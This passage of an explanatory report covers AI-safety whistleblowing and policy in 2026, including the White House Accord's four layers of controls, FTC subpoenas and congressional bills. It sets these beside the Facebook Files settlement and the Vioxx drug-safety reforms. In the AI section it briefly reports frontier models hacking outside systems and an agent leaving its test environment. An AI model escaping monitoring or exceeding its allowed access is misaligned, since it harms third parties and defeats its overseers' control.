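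When Coxon was due to speak, the council was still considering a package of bills. Menin's bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation, much as the federal securities regulator rewards people who report fraud. Another would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers in certain circumstances. A third would require outside validation of some systems before anyone could use them in the city.

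The FTC began investigating AI companies over the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Coxon's post and the replies did not prompt the investigation, but they may have given investigators new questions to ask, since Anthropic's own staff were now saying publicly that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

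### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for all AI, not only for systems that surpass people. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that each company should establish:

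1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
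4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with them.

If a monitoring program at one of these companies fails to detect that an agent has left its test environment, the internal team should find the gap under the Accord. The auditor should find it if the team doesn't, and the board committee should make managers fix it. A working version of this system might have caught the early signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in.

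However, everyone who does the checking works for the company, sits on its board or is hired by it. The Accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the arrangement but cannot punish a company that misses a deadline, because the Accord has no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

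The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines. The companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and until 31 January 2027 to write standards for their controls and set up the board committees. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports the January deadline. The companies are supposed to monitor "key areas" of risk, but nobody had fully defined those areas, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report that relays the American site Semafor.

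The Accord still has some value. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, so six of the most important companies have now promised something that the state was unable to make them do. A public promise can also create legal risk, because a regulator or an investor can accuse a company of deception if it says it has independent auditors and doesn't. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised clients to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

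The evidence suggests that disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the summer's break-ins helped bring about the Accord. Its line about unintended hacking describes what the companies had disclosed, and Basu presents the Accord as Washington's answer to a run of safety failures. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that anger over data centres had become a problem for Republicans before the November election. It also cites a 17–20 September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good.

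Coxon's post may have raised those numbers and made it harder for the White House to do nothing. Neither Trump nor the companies cited it in these accounts, so its contribution is unproven. The Accord contains nothing Coxon had asked for. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and seemed to treat the matter as closed.

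### The election and the bills of December

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By WilmerHale's count they took 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. The firm called AI a newly prominent campaign issue, but the worries it listed were lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, not extinction. Candidates who supported regulating AI did well, according to the Center for AI Safety, though in a Democratic landslide it is hard to know how much their position on AI helped them.

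WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. If Congress wants to investigate Coxon's claims, it will be able to demand the internal documents he didn't publish.

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the outgoing Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could have models tested and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

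Schiff's bill would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Coxon had warned that everyone could be dead by the end of the decade. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what he suggested, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

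Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was working on the subject before Coxon resigned. In June she and the California Republican Jay Obernolte had released a 269-page draft that would have required outside audits of frontier developers, as ML Strategies reported. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing many of their own AI rules for three years. None of the December proposals contains such a ban. The break-ins, the post, the polls and the election all happened between June and December, so the cause of the change is unproven.

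None of the three was law. The rules that did apply to frontier companies predated the post. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and the June executive order was in effect, though companies could decline its reviews.

### Should worried staff leave?

By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was better placed than Coxon to judge how a company handles safety, and his complaint had some outside support. On 29 September, the *New York Times* had reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Robinson's resignation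 still got far less attention than Coxon's, and there is no public evidence that it led to a change.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, urged safety-minded employees to quit the frontier laboratories. Chat GPT Is Eating the World had already asked whether it wouldn't have been better for everyone if Coxon had stayed and worked on the problem from within.

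Coxon's case supports arguments both for and against resigning. His post reached an audience that years of careful statements by serving staff had not, and Anthropic's chief executive had to answer it within a week. Employees who agreed with him but stayed don't seem to have slowed the company down. But resigning does little if the person then joins a competitor. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Coxon had made the same move a few months before he resigned.

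Much of the warning's credibility also came from people who still worked at Anthropic. If Hubinger and Marks had quit in August, Coxon would have been just a pretraining researcher with four months at the company, and Anthropic's only reply might have been its official statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

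## The Facebook Files, 2021, and the settlement of 2026

Unlike Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic without publishing any documents, Frances Haugen left Facebook in May 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages. Two weeks after newspaper stories based on them began to appear, Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Congress held hearings but had passed no law in response by early December 2026. The biggest result came in August 2026, almost five years after the first stories, when Facebook's parent company, called Meta since October 2021, settled with nearly every American state. It agreed to limit how long teenagers can use its apps and to pay up to about $18 billion.

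### What Haugen copied

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on misinformation. Facebook's researchers posted their findings on an internal social network, where employees could read about subjects far outside their own jobs. Before she left, Haugen photographed posts and presentations on her screen. Many covered subjects unrelated to teenagers, including human trafficking, weak moderation in languages other than English, and celebrities whom Facebook exempted from its rules.

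Haugen gave copies to Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*, who later reported on Meta's leaked chatbot rules. The *Journal* began publishing its series, *The Facebook Files*, on 13 September 2021. Her lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that Facebook had misled investors with public statements that its own research contradicted. Congress received redacted copies. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

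US law protects people who report suspected securities violations to the SEC, but no similar federal law covers someone who reports a harmful but legal product. This gave Frances Haugen a reason to tell the SEC that Instagram makes girls unhappy. The SEC has apparently never brought a public case over her complaints.

### What the research found about teenagers

The story with the most lasting consequences appeared on 14 September. It quoted a 2019 slide in which Facebook's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to another presentation, 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram.

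The samples behind these figures were small. NPR reported that the "one in three" came from about 150 girls, out of a few thousand Instagram users who took the survey. Only girls who had already reported problems with their body image answered the question about Instagram's effect, so the figure does not describe teenage girls in general. The suicide figures came from a survey of about 2,500 teenagers. By NPR's count, 16 of them traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram, and Facebook rounded that share to 1%.

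Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, objected to the *Journal*'s reading. The slide covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and for all except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Raychoudhury added that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. The surveys recorded what teenagers thought Instagram did to them, which can't establish what it actually did.

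This was mostly fair as a point about science, but it didn't explain why the public had never heard about the findings. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people can be good for mental health. That August two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, asked whether the company's own research had found harm to young people, and the company didn't mention the studies in its reply. Its failure to disclose the findings would matter more in court than the percentages.

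### A quick pause and a stalled bill

On 27 September 2021, 13 days after the story about teenagers, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, paused work on Instagram Kids, an app for children aged about 10 to 12 that never launched. His announcement discussed the *Journal*'s reporting. But 44 attorneys general had been asking Facebook to drop the plan since May, so the leak was only one cause. It probably explains why Facebook paused in September rather than months later or not at all.

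In October 2021, the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had also limited which employees could read some internal discussions of safety. Google similarly closed many of its mailing lists in the years after the Maven protest. Such restrictions make it harder for staff to leak, and also harder for them to notice a danger.

Blumenthal and Blackburn, who had led the hearings, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable measures against harms such as eating disorders, and to give minors the most protective settings by default. Civil liberties groups feared that officials would use it to make platforms remove lawful speech. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never held a vote, and it lapsed in January 2025. The sponsors reintroduced it, and in the summer of 2026 the two chambers were still working on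 competing packages.

### The states investigate

State attorneys general could act without a new law, and on 18 November 2021 a bipartisan group of them announced a joint investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led it, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday. The group's announcement cited the reports about Meta's internal research, so the leak was a direct cause of the investigation.

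Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, and can get more afterward through discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence. A leak makes both much easier, because a lawyer who has read about a particular presentation can ask for it by name, along with the emails about it and a list of the executives who received it. The company must then supply the original, and a witness may have to explain it under oath.

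On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court in California, and nine other attorneys general filed cases of their own. By the end, 29 states remained in the federal case. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms, in violation of state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and of collecting data on children under 13, in violation of a 1998 federal privacy law. Meta replied that its actions had been reasonable and lawful at all times.

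### What a company knew

In a typical deception case, the state has to show that a company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead consumers about something they cared about. Suppose a company tells parents that its app is good for teenagers, while its research director has a presentation showing that many girls feel worse about their bodies after using it. The state can put the public statement beside the presentation and argue that parents would have wanted to know about the research. It doesn't have to prove that the app made any particular girl ill. Proof that executives had seen the presentation also helps the state get larger penalties, because the company can no longer say it made an honest mistake.

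This approach also helped with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In October 2024 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Section 230 barred parts of the states' case about the apps' design. She let much of the deception case continue because it concerned Meta's own statements.

The small samples were therefore less of a problem in court than they would have been in a scientific journal. A survey of 150 girls is good evidence of what Facebook's researchers were telling their managers, even though it is poor evidence of how Instagram affects teenagers. Meta could still reasonably answer that teenagers' impressions of an app don't amount to knowledge that it harms them. One risk is that a company that sees its own studies used against it will commission fewer. Meta settled before the jury in the states' case could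 decide how much the research proved.

Stronger evidence came out later, through litigation rather than through Haugen. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Unlike the surveys in the 2021 story about teenagers, it tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Meta stopped the study and said its method was flawed.

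Attorneys general can use the same kind of law against AI companies, as California's Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI three months after settling with Meta.

### The trials of 2026

Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in a case the state had built partly on accounts its investigators ran under the names of fictional children. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her damages came to only $6 million, but thousands of people had filed similar claims.

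The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta and, like Haugen, a whistleblower, testified that the company had consistently put profit ahead of safety. On the day Haugen testified in 2021, Béjar had emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about a survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

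Mosseri took the stand on 25 August. Lawyers questioned him about internal documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teen safety, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. He denied that this was a cover-up. Zuckerberg was due to testify later, but the two sides announced a settlement the next morning.

### What Meta agreed to

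The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce like any other ruling. The table lists its main requirements for Facebook and Instagram, drawn from the joint motion, the California Attorney General's announcement and two news reports, WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* and PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

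| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Time limits | By default, users under 18 get two hours a day across both apps combined, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit |
| Notifications | Blocked by default at night and during school hours |
| Comparison with others | No display of "likes" or other reactions on minors' posts |
| Appearance | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery for minors |
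| Feed | Young users can choose one that no algorithm personalises |
| Harmful content | Age-appropriate controls on bullying and on material about eating disorders and self-harm |
| Age checks | Stronger measures to detect users under 18 and children under 13 |
| Parents | More supervision tools that are easier to use |
| Supervision | An independent auditor assesses whether Meta carries out the measures and how well they work |

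The filter ban suggests how much the states had learned since 2021. Documents that Meta had to hand over in Massachusetts's state court case showed that Zuckerberg had overruled staff who wanted to ban such filters.

Gonzalez Rogers worried that teenagers would find ways around the parental controls, and that the limits would do little for those whose parents would not or could not supervise them. She said she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak", according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*, and entered the judgment the same day.

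### Why the figures differ

The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Meta will pay them between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the New Jersey attorney general, as reported in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The payments run over ten years. California will get $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, depending on how much Meta ends up owing.

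The other $5 billion is conditional, apparently on similar restrictions reaching Meta's competitors. The agreement names TikTok, Snap and Google, which owns YouTube, as "core" members of the industry. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Meta would ever owe the conditional money, because its competitors were not part of the case. The lawyers replied that several states were already suing those companies or working on laws that could impose similar requirements.

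Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that adding this to the $17.1 billion gives roughly $18 billion, the figure Meta also used. Reports of $17 billion leave Texas out and round down. All of these totals include the conditional money, without which the two deals come to a little over $13 billion.

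Two states took part in neither deal, apparently including Florida, which had helped lead the 2021 investigation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*).

Uthmeier had a point about the money. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so even $17.1 billion is about one month's revenue, and the company has ten years to pay it. Meta had told the court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought this unlikely if not impossible.

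The time limits may cost Meta more than the payments, because it earns money by showing ads to people using its apps. A teenager who reaches the time limit on Instagram can also open TikTok, much as the Pentagon took its Maven work to another supplier. Meta (2026) publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though it might owe the states more if they did.

PPC Land points out that the judgment leaves open the claims of injured users and school districts against Meta, and some state investigations listed in an unpublished letter from Colorado's attorney general.

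### How much was Haugen's doing

Haugen helped cause both the lawsuits and the settlement. The causal link gets weaker at each step after the investigation, because the states kept finding evidence she had never seen. By August 2026 they had Béjar's testimony, other former employees' accounts and years of documents that Meta had been legally compelled to produce. Meta had also just lost to two juries, and its chief executive was about to face a third. Any of these could have persuaded it to settle, although the joint motion shows that talks had already been going on for more than two years.

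TikTok is a rough comparison. No employee had leaked its research on this scale, yet a similar group of states began investigating it in March 2022, and more than a dozen attorneys general sued it in October 2024. The states might therefore have sued Meta eventually without Haugen. But the TikTok investigation began less than six months after the Facebook Files and may have been partly prompted by them, so the comparison can't establish what would have happened if she had kept quiet.

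The speed of each change depended heavily on how much business the company stood to lose. Facebook paused Instagram Kids in 13 days and lost no users, because the app didn't exist yet. Limiting teenagers' time on Instagram threatened the company's main source of income, and it took 59 months. The states opened their investigation after two months and sued 23 months later, and Meta settled 34 months after that. A girl who was 13 when the *Journal* published its story was 17 or 18 by the settlement, and had little or no time left to benefit from the new rules.

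Meta made some changes while the case went on. In 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, with stricter default settings for privacy and messages. Child safety experts and some former employees dismissed its voluntary features as little more than cosmetic, Newsday reported. It is unproven whether the leak, the lawsuits or something else prompted the changes.

The time limits are now part of a court judgment, so Meta can't withdraw them whenever it likes. It could do that with a voluntary feature, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

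## The painkiller Vioxx and the reform of drug safety law, 1999 to 2007

Critics of the painkiller Vioxx had better evidence, from randomized trials, than Facebook's critics, who relied mostly on surveys of what teenagers thought Instagram did to them. Vioxx's manufacturer, Merck, still sold the drug for another four and a half years after the first large trial showed a problem, and withdrew it on 30 September 2004.

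Seven weeks later David Graham, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, told a Senate committee that by his estimate Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. In September 2007 Congress passed a law giving the FDA power to order studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Graham's testimony came too late to affect the withdrawal, but it was one of several causes of the law.

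### Approval with a question left open

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Each year these drugs put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500, according to an estimate cited in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000). Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so its main selling point was that it was safer for the stomach.

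But COX-1 also helps platelets stick together and form clots, while COX-2 helps the body make a substance that keeps platelets apart. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore make clots more likely. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who testified alongside Graham, said Merck's scientists knew of evidence for this by April 1998 (Senate Finance Committee hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005).

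The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Merck had submitted data on about 5,000 patients, but only 752 had taken the usual doses for a year or more. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx (0.74%) had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 (0.24%) on a placebo. One more case in the placebo group would have doubled its rate, so the difference was weak evidence. The FDA's reviewer wrote that a larger database was needed to settle the question.

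Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the senators that drugs often go on sale with some safety questions unresolved. By 2003 Vioxx was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, and about 20 million Americans reportedly took it at some point.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Merck started a trial called VIGOR in January 1999 to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Bombardier and colleagues randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either naproxen or 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. Half of the patients were in the trial for nine months or more. Those on Vioxx had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds or similar stomach problems per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for those on naproxen. (One patient-year is one person taking a drug for a year, or two people taking it for six months each.)

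In the Vioxx group, 0.4% had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group. The fuller data that Merck gave the FDA showed a fivefold difference, with 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.15 on naproxen. The published paper left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck's authors said these came after the cut-off date for the analysis, but in December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an expression of concern about the omission.

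Psaty used the rates to calculate that if 1,000 people like those in VIGOR took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, they would have about 24 fewer stomach problems, including eight serious ones, but six more heart attacks. People usually recover from the stomach problems, whereas about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. VIGOR had also excluded people who took aspirin to protect their hearts, which left out many of those at greatest risk.

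Merck replied that naproxen had protected the heart. Aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping platelets from clumping, and naproxen has a similar effect when people take it twice a day. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk of heart attack or Vioxx had raised it. Merck then checked two trials of Vioxx in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, and found no more heart attacks and strokes among those taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo.

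Internal documents from 1996 and 1997 show that Merck's scientists were already considering this explanation. They worried that older painkillers would protect the heart and make Vioxx look bad by comparison. One scientist warned that if a trial excluded aspirin, the resulting difference in heart attacks could "kill the drug".

But to explain the whole gap between 0.74 and 0.15, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, while aspirin prevented roughly a third of first heart attacks in the trials of the time. Doctors had also prescribed naproxen for about 20 years without anyone reporting such an effect. When Merck issued a press release in 2001 about Vioxx's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", the FDA called the claim "simply incomprehensible".

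### A good warning that changed little

In August 2001 Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, published a warning in the medical journal *JAMA*. They reanalysed VIGOR using data the FDA had made public, and examined two smaller Vioxx trials and a large trial of Celebrex, a competing drug that also targets COX-2. In VIGOR, patients on Vioxx were 2.4 times as likely as those on naproxen to have a heart attack, stroke or other serious clotting problem.

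VIGOR had no placebo group, so the three cardiologists compared its Vioxx patients with people who had taken a placebo in older trials of aspirin. The placebo patients had heart attacks at a rate of 0.52% a year, and the Vioxx patients at 0.74%. The comparison was weak because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart attack. The cardiologists recognised that their evidence was limited and asked for a trial designed to measure the danger.

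Merck could have run a study of Vioxx's heart risks, but the FDA had no clear power to order one once the drug was on sale. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford researcher, told the senators about a slide prepared for Merck's executives, first reported by the *New York Times*, which said there was "no compelling marketing need" for such a study. Kweder argued in defence that Merck already had other long trials under way, which would also detect heart attacks.

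Merck had sponsored Singh's lectures on painkillers. After VIGOR he repeatedly asked the company for more data, and when it didn't provide the data, he added a slide to his lectures showing a man hiding under a blanket. He testified that he was then told a Merck executive could make life "very difficult" for him at Stanford. A colleague complained to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, and the threats stopped.

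The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the drug's label did not change until April 2002, 22 months later. Kweder admitted that such a change normally takes several months at most. The FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck, and the heart risk went under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". The negotiations had begun before the *JAMA* article appeared, so the article's effect on the label is unproven. Graham testified that the new label made no difference to how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

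Some buyers acted without waiting for the FDA. Group Health Cooperative, a health plan for which Psaty did research, looked at the VIGOR results and decided not to add Vioxx to its list of approved drugs.

### Why a placebo trial settled the matter

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. People with a history of polyps weren't in pain, so they could be given a placebo for three years, which would have been cruel to people with arthritis. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes this trial, called APPROVe, which compared 1,287 people who took 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day with 1,299 who took a placebo. Outside experts who didn't know which pill a patient had taken decided whether each suspected heart attack or stroke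 was real.

| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke | 46 | 26 |
| Rate per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The Vioxx group's rate was 1.92 times the placebo group's. Allowing for chance, the true figure was probably between 1.2 and 3.1. Merck had explained the VIGOR result by saying that naproxen protected the heart, but it could not explain this result the same way because a placebo has no such effect. Naproxen might still have some protective effect, but Vioxx was doing harm at a normal dose.

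The trial's independent safety board recommended stopping it about two months early. Merck received the data on 24 September 2004 and announced six days later that it would withdraw Vioxx, although Gilmartin believed the company could have kept selling the drug with a new label. In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits from former users and their families.

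Merck emphasised that the two groups in APPROVe had similar rates for the first 18 months. Psaty warned at the hearing that there were too few data to say when the risk began. In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the APPROVe paper, because the test for a change in risk over time no longer gave a clear result when run as the paper described. The correction withdrew the claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months.

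### From individual risk to a national estimate

After VIGOR, Graham had begun his own study with the health care provider Kaiser Permanente. It used the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on lower doses of Vioxx.

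This study was weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because doctors chose who took which drug. Graham's team had data on 23 risk factors for heart attack, but not on obesity. Kweder pointed out that the study's result for lower doses of Vioxx was similar to its results for two older painkillers, naproxen and diclofenac.

In his written statement, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham gave two estimates of the extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths nationwide. The first, based on the Kaiser study, was nearly 28,000, which he considered very conservative. The second, based on the risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe, was 88,000 to 139,000.

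The larger estimate depends on three numbers: how often people have heart attacks without the drug, how much the drug multiplies that rate, and how many patient-years of the drug Americans used. The table shows the calculation, using round numbers chosen to give a result close to Graham's lower figure.

| | Usual dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks per 1,000 people a year without Vioxx | 8 | 8 |
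| Rate on Vioxx | Twice as high | Five times as high |
| Extra heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years | 8 | 32 |
| Patient-years of use | 6 million | 1.25 million |
| Extra heart attacks | 48,000 | 40,000 |

The total is 88,000. If the rate without Vioxx is 12.5 per 1,000 instead of 8, the total rises to 137,500, close to Graham's upper figure. At the usual dose in the table, an individual's risk rises by less than one percentage point a year. Gilmartin was therefore right to quote the FDA as saying that any one patient's risk was very small, but the national total could still be very large.

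Graham's critics disputed several of his assumptions:

- **Naproxen had no protective effect.** The fivefold figure for the high dose comes from VIGOR. If naproxen prevented a quarter of heart attacks, Vioxx multiplied the normal rate by only 3.75, and the 40,000 in the table falls to 27,500.
- **The risk began with the first pill.** Gilmartin said it began only after 18 months of continuous use, which would exclude most people who took Vioxx briefly. The later correction to the APPROVe paper weakened this objection.
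- **Many of the victims died.** Graham thought 30–40% probably did, which implies between about 26,000 and 56,000 deaths. Kweder replied that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a model, and that death rates in VIGOR were the same in both groups. But neither trial had enough deaths to rule out a moderate difference.

Kweder also argued that the heart attacks had to be weighed against the stomach bleeding that Vioxx prevented, which Graham's total leaves out. The estimate could also be too high or too low because trial patients differ from the public. Many people who took Vioxx, for example, had worse hearts than the patients in VIGOR.

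Nobody can know the exact number. Merck offered no estimate of its own, and Gilmartin called the others speculation. Topol had estimated up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes, but his method was similar to Graham's, so his figure gives Graham's only limited support. Psaty said that tens of thousands of patients may have been harmed, which is probably the safest summary.

### How the FDA treated Graham

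In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster concluding that nobody should take high-dose Vioxx. He testified that his managers pressed him to change this conclusion, and that he softened it because he feared they would otherwise stop him from presenting the study. Kweder said in a written statement that colleagues raised scientific questions and that Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily. According to Graham, a manager called the study "a scientific rumor" on 22 September, eight days before the withdrawal.

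The night before the hearing, the FDA's acting head called Graham a maverick who did not follow the agency's protocols. Graham had feared for his job and consulted a whistleblower group, according to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*. The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, who later wrote the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, defended Graham, saying the remarks looked like an attempt to intimidate a witness. Graham kept his job.

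Graham also named five other drugs that he thought needed urgent attention: Accutane, Bextra, Crestor, Meridia and Serevent. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior and the manufacturers disputed this. Bextra left the market in 2005 and Meridia in 2010, both over safety, but doctors still widely prescribe Crestor for high cholesterol.

He complained more broadly about how the FDA was organised. The office that approved a drug also decided what to do if it later proved dangerous, so its staff had to admit their own mistake before they could act. The safety office could only advise them. Graham, Psaty and Singh all wanted an independent body for drug safety.

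### A law that Congress had to renew

On 5 November 2004, 13 days before Graham testified, the FDA announced that it would ask the Institute of Medicine, a respected scientific body, to study the country's drug safety system. Graham told the senators not to expect "anything meaningful" from the study.

The institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, appeared in September 2006. It found that the FDA had too little money for safety work and unclear powers over drugs already on sale. It recommended that Congress let the agency impose conditions on companies after approval and penalise those that didn't comply. It also called for the safety office to share authority with the office that approves drugs, but did not recommend a separate agency.

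Since 1992, drug companies had paid fees that covered much of the cost of reviewing their products, under a law that Congress had to renew every five years. It was next due to expire on 30 September 2007. Without a renewal, the FDA faced laying off about 2,000 employees and companies faced long delays for new drugs, so even legislators who disliked regulation wanted a bill to pass. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike Enzi had already drafted safety measures that could go into the bill.

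Everyone knew the date of this policy window in advance, so supporters of reform didn't have to rely on public anger lasting until their proposal was ready. They also got some fresh attention in May 2007, when Nissen published an analysis linking Avandia, a popular diabetes drug, to heart attacks. President George W. Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act on 27 September, three days before the deadline.

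The Act lets the FDA order a company to run a study or trial after approval if evidence of a serious risk emerges. It also sets a timetable for label changes. After the FDA notifies a company of a new danger, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. Discussions can normally last another 30 days, and the FDA then has 15 days to order a change. That adds up to about two and a half months, compared with the 22 months it took to change the Vioxx label. Companies that disobey can be fined up to $10 million in a single case.

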